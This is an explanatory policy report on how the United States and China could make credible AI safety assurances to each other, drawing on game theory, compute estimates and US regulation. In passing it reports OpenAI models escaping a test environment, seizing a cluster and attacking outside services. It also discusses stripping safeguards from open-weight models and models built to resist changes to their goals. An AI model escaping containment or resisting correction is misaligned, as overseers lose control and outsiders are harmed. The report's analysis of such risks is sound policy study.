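# Credible safety assurances between rival states on AI catastrophe and misuse

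## Rival states, shared AI risks and the idea of an assurance

An assurance between states is a promise meant to convince a rival that a state will not do, or allow, something the rival fears. Governments have long exchanged such promises about armies and nuclear weapons. The United States and China, the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), now have reason to exchange them about AI as well. But if the United States told China that the most capable American models were safe and well guarded, China would have little reason to believe it on the statement alone, because a government with something to hide would say the same thing. The United States would have the same problem with a Chinese assurance.

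### Models, weights and compute

An AI model of the kind at issue consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers produce the weights through training, in which software runs the model on huge quantities of text and other data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Running a finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or alter it by training it further.

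Training and inference both need compute, the computing power of specialised chips that companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres. Analysts usually count it in H100-equivalents, after a chip made by the American company Nvidia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the conversion divides a chip's peak number of operations per second by the H100's. The measure is rough because it leaves out memory and the links between chips. *Huawei Horinger* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts one Chinese data centre, in Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts of power and $6.4 billion. The work relied partly on satellite images, since outsiders can see a building of this size, though not a copy of a model's weights on a disk. On current trends, the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, according to the *International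 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Even the low end is more than twenty times Horinger's supply.

Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet. Others, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so a rival state can test them independently. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates advanced AI, did this for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), downloading the weights from a public website and running the model on its own servers. Chinese officials cannot do that with a closed American model. But CAISI notes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, including its trained refusal to help with dangerous requests. Beijing therefore could not say that GLM-5.2 was well guarded, though it might say so about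 models that Chinese companies have not released.

### Three fears

A government may fear three different things from a rival's AI.

One shared risk is an accident or a loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, a limited case occurred in July 2026, when several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Such an attack need not stay within one country. IFP expects the danger to grow if companies hand AI research over to AI, since models could then improve faster than the methods for monitoring them. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, US national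 security adviser from 2021 to 2025, warns that armed forces are using AI to make decisions faster, and that their systems could start or escalate a conflict by mistake.

Another fear is that criminals or terrorists could use AI, for example, to cripple infrastructure with cyberattacks or make a new biological weapon. Some of the evidence comes from tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, found that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies only to small, weakly protected targets.

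The remaining fear is that the other state will use AI on purpose to dominate. In the extreme case, it would gain what theorists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of everyone else. Milder forms of this fear are already part of public debate. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, writes that China's ruling party uses AI to repress dissidents, hack foreign governments and strengthen its army. Anthropic is not neutral, because it competes with Chinese developers. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in an article that "hostile forces" could turn AI against China's political system. Chen named Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of tools that make it easier to find and exploit software flaws.

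Loss of control and terrorist misuse are shared dangers, because an escaped system or an engineered virus would harm both countries and benefit neither government. Domination is not a shared danger, since one state may want to dominate the other. A state therefore has a self-interested reason to honor a promise to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but honoring a promise not to exploit a lead in AI would go against its interest.

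Governments appear to recognise the risks they share. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece, finds the same four concerns in many countries' policies: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. It also cites the US Treasury secretary, who said in May 2026 that the two powers would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists. Most of this evidence consists of frameworks, guidance and draft laws that each country wrote for itself, and countries can name the same concern but disagree about what it covers. For example, Chen's list of threats includes mass-produced "political rumors", which would cover much speech that American law protects.

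A state that is harmed would also find it hard to tell which of these fears had come true. If an AI-driven cyberattack from an American data centre hit a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials could not tell from the damage alone whether the cause was an escaped model, a criminal with a rented account or the US military.

### How an assurance differs from its neighbours

A state makes a threat when it says it will punish a rival for a particular action, as in "if you build that data centre, we will sabotage it". It gives an assurance when it says what it will refrain from doing or will prevent, often on condition that the rival holds back too, as in "if you leave it unbuilt, we will not build ours". Threats usually depend on an implied assurance, since a rival that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to comply.

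A treaty is a legal agreement that can contain many assurances, but a government can also give an assurance in a speech or a joint statement. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed, without signing a treaty, the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalls that even this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate.

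Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, visits and exchanges of data, help rival states understand each other and can lower suspicion without either state promising anything about the act the other fears. The American and Chinese officials and experts who met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI risks were building confidence in this sense, though the meeting produced no significant results.

A guarantee goes further than an assurance because the state giving it vouches for the outcome. A government can promise to guard model weights to a stated standard, but it cannot honestly guarantee that no one will ever steal them. After the events of July 2026, it could hardly guarantee that no model will ever escape its developer's control either. A rival can reasonably ask for promises about conduct that bears on these dangers, such as which tests developers run and who may handle the weights.

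Published test results are harder to classify. If Washington reported that a model had passed its safety tests, that would be evidence about that one model. The report would become part of an assurance only if Washington also promised something, for instance that American companies would not deploy models that fail.

### The gap between the United States and China

The size of one side's lead affects what each side fears and what it can offer. Several bodies have tried to measure the gap between American and Chinese models. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to match earlier American ones. CAISI (2026) did much the same for the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, using tests it chose itself. The UK AI Security Institute examined only the cyber skills of open-weight models. Clark (2026) quotes its figures in *Import AI 465*. Stanford University's yearly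 AI Index compares scores directly, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

| Source | Date of estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best US models, all-round index | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Stanford, in Caixin Global | April 2026 | Top models' performance | 2.7% |
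| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| UK AI Security Institute, in Clark | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 through most of 2025) |

The same models can be described as 2.7% apart or eight months apart. CAISI measured 97% for DeepSeek V4 and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a set of mathematics contest problems. On a harder, unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Including tests on which every leading model gets a nearly perfect score brings the models' averages closer together.

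CAISI corrects for this by estimating a capability for each model and a difficulty for each task, so that the chance of success depends on the difference between the two. On the resulting scale, each additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so the American model's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high.

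CAISI is part of the US government, so a Chinese reader might discount its findings. But it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a faulty set-up. The tests that DeepSeek chose for its technical report implied a lag of only about two months, and DeepSeek had an interest in making its model look strong. A developer that had to show its model was harmless would have an interest in making it look weak, so its choice of tests would deserve no more trust.

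Rankings also change quickly. ABC News reports that Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on one public ranking in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September. The gap in the most dangerous skills can be much wider than a lag of a few months suggests. When UK AISI and CAISI asked models to write working attacks on 41 known software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

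These figures describe only models that outsiders can use. They leave out unreleased systems, such as the OpenAI systems that escaped in July 2026, so neither government can judge the other's best internal model from a public ranking. China's position also depends partly on the United States. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China achieves with its own chips, talent and data from what it derives from the United States, for instance through smuggled chips or distillation (training one model on another's outputs). They argue that the useful figure for anyone considering a slowdown is the gap that would remain once American progress slowed, which today's lag in months does not measure.

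The American lead is far larger in compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI also expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Smuggling makes China's total compute hard to measure. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of the country's compute. Because the high figure is more than five times the low one, nobody outside China can say with much precision what a Chinese promise about compute would have to cover.

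Private firms own most of what the US government might make promises about. Five US companies hold over 70% of the world's AI compute, and Google alone holds about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

### Why rivals might want assurances

The usual argument for racing treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument in order to reject it, using AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. In the game, each state gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A state that races alone gets 4, and its rival gets 0. Racing gives a state a higher payoff whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather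 than 0), so both race and both end up worse off than if neither had.

An assurance is useless in that game because a state would prefer to race even if it fully believed its rival's promise to hold back. But the payoff of 4 makes sense only if winning is worth having. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race makes catastrophes more likely for the winner too, and that being first may not bring domination.

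Suppose that these risks cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5, an illustrative figure. Holding back is now the best reply to a rival that holds back, and racing is still the best reply to one that races. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Its outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is the better choice when *p* exceeds 0.8. An assurance is useful here if it can raise the rival's confidence that the state giving it will hold back to above 0.8.

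The exact threshold means little because the payoffs are invented, but people do disagree about what the payoffs should be. Someone who thinks that the first state to build AGI will rule the rest, and that accidents are unlikely, will keep the 4 and see no point in promises, while someone who takes loss of control seriously will choose a lower number.

Assurances might also reduce the risk of preventive attack. A government that expects its rival to dominate it with AI has a motive to attack before the system is finished. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find such an attack most plausible when the rival will not or cannot credibly commit to not using AGI for domination. Removing that motive would require a promise about domination, the issue on which the two sides' interests are most opposed. A promise about terrorists or accidents would not be enough.

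Fewer false alarms seem the easiest benefit to achieve. If the US government had already told Beijing which military decisions it leaves to humans and how it guards its strongest models, and Beijing had grounds to believe it, Chinese officials facing the power grid failure described earlier would have some reason to ask questions before retaliating. But if Beijing believed a false promise, those officials might lose their time to respond. A state that holds back because it believed a false promise gets the zero in the payoffs above, so it has good reason to ask its rival for more than a promise.

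## What makes an assurance credible

### Why words alone fail

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses a simple case to show why a rival learns nothing from a statement that a state can make without risk or sacrifice. One state is deciding how much to take from another, which can first announce what it would fight to keep. If a firm announcement always led the first state to take less, the second would make one whether or not it meant to fight, so the first would learn nothing from it. Game theorists call statements of this kind cheap talk.

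Rivals also discount true statements. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Russia did go to war, but the warning hardly moved German leaders, who knew that Russia had reason to say the same thing if it was bluffing. Three days earlier, Germany's secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon argues that a statement carries information only if it comes with a downside that a state with other intentions might not accept. Possible damage to a state's reputation can sometimes be that downside, if two states expect to deal with each other often enough in similar circumstances.

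A state that fully understood its rival's intentions might still have grounds to doubt the rival's promise, because the rival may have reason to break it later. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Although they understand each other perfectly, neither can convincingly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings keep many business partners honest, but they do not help here because the victim of a broken promise would be dead and unable to retaliate.

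Powell (2006) traces several commitment problems, including preventive war and disputes over territory that affects future strength (such as the Golan Heights), to a common mechanism in which a large, rapid shift in power can cause bargaining to break down. AI could cause such a shift. A forum essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's analysis to the months before one state builds superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems are the greater danger.

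In the literature on the subject, a credible commitment is a promise that others believe because the promiser will still have an interest in keeping it when the time comes, or will be unable to break it. The classic way for a state to make its commitments more credible is to limit its own freedom of action, or "tie its own hands". Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on it, traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued for it in the 1950s.

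In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply these ideas to a particularly hard case, which is how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They use "trampling" to mean using such an advantage to destroy a rival's sovereignty.

### Four ways to attach a cost

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can tie hands, by arranging to suffer later if they break a commitment, or sink costs, by incurring a cost up front. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that these differ both in when the state incurs the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the state does next. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of signal.

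| Signal | When the state pays | Does the cost depend on its later conduct? | An example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only a breach triggers it | A public rule that American models must respect other states' sovereignty |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Money spent on research into making models follow such rules |
| Installment cost | Later | No | A fixed commitment to fund that research for ten years |
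| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, good conduct recovers it | AI chips placed in another country's custody |

Fearon and Quek mostly have threats in mind, where a state wants to show that it will fight. Patell and Guest adapt the scheme to a state that wants to show it will hold back.

One proposed way for a government to tie its hands is to use model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. Developers train models to follow these documents, with imperfect results. The US government could have developers include respect for sovereignty, a principle it has already endorsed in the United Nations Charter. It could also require a public process for changing the text, an audit whenever someone removes the principle, and tight limits on who may use a model that lacks it. A later administration that wanted AI's help in violating China's sovereignty would then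 have to change the rules in public or evade them and risk exposure.

Patell and Guest expect the penalty for breaking an assurance to be small. It consists mostly of what theorists call audience costs, the damage a leader suffers at home and abroad for breaking a public promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to Beijing, particularly if the United States gained from it.

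Sunk and installment costs often come together. Quek's example is an American nuclear base that shows resolve to defend an ally. Preparing European airbases to hold nuclear weapons was a sunk cost of $384 million in total, and running one base is an installment cost of roughly $260 million a year. The research spending in the table also has both parts, but it would reveal little about American intentions because governments and companies want models that follow instructions anyway. Patell and Guest think this spending would have limited value unless the government also publicly promised restraint.

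The chips in the table's last row would be in escrow, meaning a third party holds an asset and returns it only if the owner keeps an agreement. If an escrow returned the asset on a fixed date, the United States could behave well until then and attack the day after. Chips avoid this problem because their owner can use them remotely. The United States could leave many of them indefinitely in a country it does not control, run its models on them over the internet, and forfeit them if it broke its promise.

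Two difficulties remain. First, the deposit would have to be a large share of American compute, or the United States could manage without it, but a deposit small enough for Congress to accept may be too small to restrain a state that expects to dominate the world. Second, a state strong enough to overpower China might also be strong enough to take back its chips. Patell and Guest answer that the host could destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack, which would force the United States to strike two targets at once. They concede that no such arrangement is politically likely today.

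Quek tested all four signals in experiments and found that each made a commitment more credible when the cost was high. When the cost was low, only reducible costs did so, which is encouraging for escrow. However, the experiments measured what people believed, and people can be wrong to believe a signal.

### Why an aggressive state would pay too

Sunk costs make an assurance credible when a sincere state is more willing to bear them than an insincere one. Patell and Guest use a simple game to argue that a decisive advantage reverses this. State A is about to gain such an advantage. It may be aggressive, or it may be restrained and have no wish to dominate state B, and only A knows which. A chooses a signal, and B then decides whether to attack before A becomes too strong. If B waits, A gains its advantage and decides whether to use it.

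Suppose an attack by B would leave each side worse off by 10, and exploiting B would be worth 50 to an aggressive A. A restrained A would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to avoid the attack. An aggressive A would accept up to 60, because avoiding the attack saves it 10 and lets it gain 50 later. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore also deter the restrained one, so B learns nothing from seeing A bear it. These numbers are invented, but the paper proves the result in general. Installment costs fail in the same way, since A bears them whether or not it exploits B.

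A penalty can instead fall only on a state that breaks its promise. If trampling B would bring A a penalty of 50 or more, even an aggressive A has nothing to gain from it. Both kinds of state would accept this arrangement, so B still cannot tell which kind it faces, but it no longer needs to know. Tying hands and reducible costs can therefore work in principle, provided the penalty is at least as large as the gain.

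### What can change after the promise

That proviso is hard to meet because of what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. It rests on four premises:

1. A rival believes a promise today partly because someone could punish a breach.
2. AI may make the promiser much stronger before it has to decide whether to keep its word.
3. A much stronger state would gain more from a breach and suffer less from the punishment.
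4. The rival can foresee all this now.

A rival may reasonably doubt a promise that would certainly be kept under present conditions, because AI could change those conditions. Forfeiting a trillion-dollar deposit would be a heavy loss for the United States today, but perhaps a light one if AI had multiplied its economy several times over. International audience costs depend on other countries having future chances to retaliate, and a dominant state might leave them none.

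The premise most open to challenge is that AI will shift power far enough to give one state a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest themselves say it is unclear whether such an advantage is technically possible, since the state would need to reduce the expected damage from nuclear retaliation to a tolerable level. They also think that a state with this advantage would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant if it could become rich and admired by peaceful means, though probably not enough to make its promise credible.

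The type shift problem would arise even if power stayed the same. A signal can show at most what today's leaders want, but leaders leave office, and those who stay may change their minds as domination becomes feasible. No official has held power on this scale, so a record of moderation is weak evidence of how anyone would use it. A rival therefore has to estimate the chance that a restrained state will have become aggressive by the time it can act.

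In the game, B will wait only if the chance of being trampled later is no greater than the harm from attacking now divided by the harm from being trampled. If being trampled would be ten times as bad as a preventive war, B will tolerate a chance of at most 10%. The United States elects a president every four years, so a Chinese planner might well put the chance higher. Laws that bind later governments might help, as might regular diplomacy, which gives the rival fresh evidence of what the current leaders want.

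The analysis so far assumes a rival that is sure a decisive advantage is coming. Patell and Guest reply to both problems that real governments will be much less sure. China might doubt that AI can provide such an advantage, that the United States will get it, or that Washington would use it for conquest. It might also expect to catch up within a few years, in which case American restraint would need to last only that long.

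An example with invented numbers shows how much these doubts matter. Suppose China will attack if it sees more than a 10% chance of being trampled by the United States. It thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 60% chance that the United States would then trample China. Multiplying these gives a 15% chance of being trampled, so China attacks. If American measures lower the 60% to 30%, the overall chance falls to 7.5% and China waits. If China were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, the measures would have to lower the 60% to 10%.

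The reply is strongest while AI's military potential remains unclear. If China later saw a 90% chance that a decisive advantage is possible and a 90% chance that the United States would get it, the product would be 24% even with the same measures in place. Assurances that satisfy a rival now could therefore stop satisfying it as AI improves, even if the United States keeps them all.

### Giving up the ability

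A rival that had become nearly certain would want the United States to give up the ability to trample it. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. It could concern a model's capabilities, so that the model could not design a new superweapon, or its propensities, so that it would refuse to design one for anyone. The same idea applies to weapons such as an "active shield", which can fire only after an enemy has attacked. A simpler version would be a missile that disables itself on entering a particular country's airspace.

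Nobody knows how to build such guarantees. If they worked, and rivals could confirm that they did, they would solve the power shift problem, because it would not matter how much the United States stood to gain. They would also solve the type shift problem, because an aggressive successor would inherit the same restrictions.

Developers cannot yet make models refuse harmful requests reliably, and anyone who holds the weights can cheaply train the refusals away. China would therefore need evidence of how a model behaves, evidence that no one had altered it since it was tested, and evidence that no unknown model was running in an undeclared data centre. The United States would have to supply this evidence without revealing how to build such a model.

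Even a model that always obeyed its restrictions would leave a gap in the assurance, because people can keep using its inventions without its help. If a model refused every request about weapons but helped develop better sensors, the US military could still use those sensors to track Chinese nuclear submarines. Closing this gap would mean barring AI from much ordinary science, a major sacrifice for the country that made the promise.

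Another gap is that a model that would never assist an attack might help build a successor that would. Patell and Guest consider making every model refuse to work on a successor that lacks the guarantee, so that each new model keeps the restriction. But such a model would resist attempts to change its goals, and researchers regard the ability to make such changes as an important protection against loss of control. An attempt to reassure China that the United States won't use AI to dominate it could therefore increase the risk of losing control of AI, which threatens both countries.

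Automatic punishment would be less ambitious. In one example from Patell and Guest, a switch would cut power to important American military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran offers a loose precedent. Once a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. A false alarm could be disastrous with data centres, because an enemy that faked evidence of an American strike could disable American forces and then attack.

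### When keeping a promise pays

Most promises about AI safety ask for less than the surrender of a decisive advantage. Whether a state has reason to keep one depends on a simple comparison. Let *G* be what the state gains by cheating, *q* the chance that others detect the cheating in time, *P* the penalty they would then impose, and *L* the state's own expected loss from the danger that cheating adds. The state has reason to keep its promise when

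*G* < *qP* + *L*.

Detection is timely only if it comes while the penalty can still hurt the violator, so the power shift problem affects both *q* and *P*. The table applies the condition to a promise to test whether new models can help with biological weapons before releasing them, and to a promise not to use AI to dominate the rival. All the numbers are invented and in arbitrary units.

| | Skipping the tests | Bidding for dominance |
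|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating (*G*) | 2 | 100 |
| Chance of timely detection (*q*) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Penalty (*P*) | 4 | 40 |
| Own expected loss (*L*) | 3 (1% chance of losing 300) | 3 (1% chance of losing 300) |
| Total deterrent (*qP* + *L*) | 4.2 | 39 |
| Reason to keep the promise? | Yes | No |

In the first case, the state would keep its promise even if nobody could detect a breach, because the expected loss from the added risk of an epidemic (3) exceeds the gain from an earlier release (2). But this depends on how large its leaders believe the risk is. If they put the added risk at 0.2% instead of 1%, their expected loss falls to 0.6 and the total deterrent to 1.8, which is less than the gain. Raising the chance of detection from 30% to anything above 35% would make the deterrent large enough again. Fairly weak verification can be enough for a promise of this kind, because self-interest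 already gives the state much of its reason to comply.

In the bid for dominance, perfect detection would raise the total only to 43, against a gain of 100. If AI had meanwhile made the state so strong that the penalty fell from 40 to 5, the total would be below 8. At the original penalty, the state would keep its promise only if its leaders believed the bid itself carried more than a 21% chance of the catastrophe.

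For the promise to be credible, the rival must also believe that the condition holds. China cannot observe how much American leaders fear an engineered virus, so it has to judge from what they do. Heavy spending on safety research would be some evidence of fear, though little evidence of whether a state wants to dominate. Good defences can weaken the promise, because a country with excellent vaccines and air filtration would lose less in an epidemic, and its own exposure would give it less reason to keep its word.

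Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reach a closely related condition. The devices in their title are proposed processors, attached to AI chips, that could prove to outsiders how someone had used a chip or block forbidden uses. Their model has two powers that have agreed to limit AI development, either of which could secretly defect and restart the race. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning the race is worth *U*, and losing it is worth 0, as is a catastrophe. If *d* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and *w* is the chance that the first to defect wins if it does not, neither side has reason to defect when

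*U*(1 − *d*)*w* < 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's example, *U* is 1.5 and *d* is 10%, so the agreement is stable as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74%. They defend the 10% partly by citing a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Respondents were not assuming an uncontrolled race, which would presumably be more dangerous.

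A little algebra turns their condition into one with the same three parts as the condition above:

*U* − 1 < *U*(1 − *w*) + *Uwd*.

The left side is the gain from winning rather than keeping the agreement. The right side is the expected harm from losing the race plus the expected harm from a catastrophe. At the 74% threshold these are 0.39 and 0.11, which add up to the gain of 0.5. Detection matters because a rival that discovers the cheating early can start racing again, which pulls *w* back towards 50%. The model has no separate penalty such as sanctions, which would add to the right side and make the agreement more stable.

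The paper also claims that once *d* exceeds 1/*U*, cooperation is stable whatever the defector's chance of winning. This appears to be a mistake, since the condition gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*U*. If *U* is 1.5, the risk of catastrophe has to exceed one in three, not two in three as the printed formula implies.

The result is sensitive to how much a state values winning. If *U* is 2 and the risk of catastrophe stays at 10%, the agreement fails once the first defector's chance of winning passes 56%. Aarne and Petrie consider 1.5 reasonable but note that *U* could lie between 2 and 10 for a state that valued each additional piece of territory as much as the last. If *U* is 10, it would take at least an 80% risk of catastrophe to deter a defector with an even chance of winning. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than destruction. As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, most governments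 would prefer defeat, and allowing for this would make defection more tempting.

### Whether a lead helps

The condition also matters to a dispute about American strategy. IFP argues that the United States should extend its lead in AI to gain leverage in negotiations and time to manage the risks. Tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the compute advantage from about tenfold to well over a hundredfold and add several months to today's lead of about eight months. Curbing distillation by Chinese companies could add about seven months more, according to an estimate from American industry, which would benefit from the crackdown. In the best case, IFP says, the lead might exceed two years.

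The size of a developer's lead affects how credible its safety promises are. A developer two years ahead gains little by skipping three months of extra tests, because it would still be far in front after running them, while one only three months ahead might lose first place. Each delay also leaves the country that is behind further back. A larger American lead could therefore make Chinese safety promises harder to keep.

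Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count efforts to slow competitors down as part of racing, and warn that racing can persuade a rival that mutual restraint is impossible. IFP wants the extra time a lead would provide partly for safety work, but Chinese officials who watched Washington cut off their supply of chips would have to take that purpose on trust. A state that sees itself falling behind also has a growing motive to steal model weights or sabotage data centres, and successful theft could erase much of the lead.

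A large lead would also make domination plausible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being slightly ahead would bring a decisive advantage, but they think being very far ahead might. By their reasoning, China has more to fear from a two-year American lead than from an eight-month one, so an American promise not to exploit the longer lead would need stronger backing. China's promise not to dominate the United States would be easier to believe, because China would be less able to break it.

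Aarne and Petrie's model also suggests that a growing lead gives the leader less reason to accept limits, unless its rival offers concessions. With *U* at 1.5, a leader with an 80% chance of winning does better by joining an agreement only if it believes the risk of catastrophe is above 17%. At a 90% chance of winning, that threshold rises to 26%.

An American lead in AI makes it easier for the United States to keep promises about testing and the pace of development, but it also makes it harder for China to believe that the United States won't seek domination. The United States can use its leverage to extract concessions from China without giving China any reason to trust it. To reassure China, the United States would have to visibly give up some of its lead, for example by moving compute from AI research to safety work under outside inspection.

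Aarne and Petrie expect a leading state to prefer a promise that leaves it free to advance as long as it does not threaten other states' sovereignty. They expect a lagging state to want limits on how far anyone can pull ahead, and to press for them early, while it still has the military and economic strength to bargain. If the American lead does grow towards two years, China would be best placed to demand such limits before the gap gets that wide.

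## Whether a government can bind its companies and its successors

In the United States, private companies do most of the work that a promise about testing or the pace of AI development would restrict. China would believe such a promise only if it thought the US government could make those companies comply and that later administrations would keep doing so. China's leaders face fewer legal obstacles at home, but outsiders have more trouble finding out what they have ordered.

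### What Washington can require of developers

The main federal policy on advanced models is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directs security agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. That part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

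Trump could not have gone much further on his own authority. According to a Just Security commentary, compulsory licensing would need an existing or new statute, and courts would quickly block any attempt without one. Free-speech law may be another obstacle. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether model weights count as speech. If they do, judges would be suspicious of any rule that made developers get permission before publishing them.

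Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls instead. It told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone. They were offline for 18 days (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). The department lifted the controls once Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards (*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, 2026).

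The order's legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. But the regulation the department cited concerns military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, while the letter covered foreigners from every country. The rules do treat the release of technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export. But a Fable user only sends prompts and reads replies, without seeing the weights, and the department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The department could answer that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its replies. The essay argues that this is unconvincing, because the same rules exempt compiled software even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.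 Rozenshtein (2026) called the authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, but he was writing the day before the letter became public. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

Even if the courts accepted this use of export controls, it would be a poor basis for a safety promise. The controls govern foreigners' access to a model. They do not let the government decide what a company trains or how its American staff use a model internally, and the OpenAI models that escaped in July were unreleased. A developer able to check its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans. Chinese officials might reasonably see the episode as proof that Washington can cut China off from American AI, which would do little to reassure them about accidents.

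The threat of export controls does give the government informal influence. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited for approval before a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes this as licensing in practice. The think tank politically opposes the administration, but Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, has made a similar point approvingly, that export controls can rein in developers (Stan 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

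Washington may therefore have more control over companies than its published rules suggest, but that does not help Beijing, which cannot read the unpublished ones. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and had not released it by 13 October. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it rules out one obvious way for China to check an American model.

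### State laws and bills in Congress

According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, California's SB 53, passed in 2025, has developers of the most advanced AI models design their own risk management, disclose the evidence behind it and report serious incidents. Government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Anyone can read these laws, and Chinese officials could learn something from the published documents. But the US Constitution bars states from making treaties, and Congress can override state laws, so Washington could not promise China that SB 53 would last unless Congress agreed not to override it.

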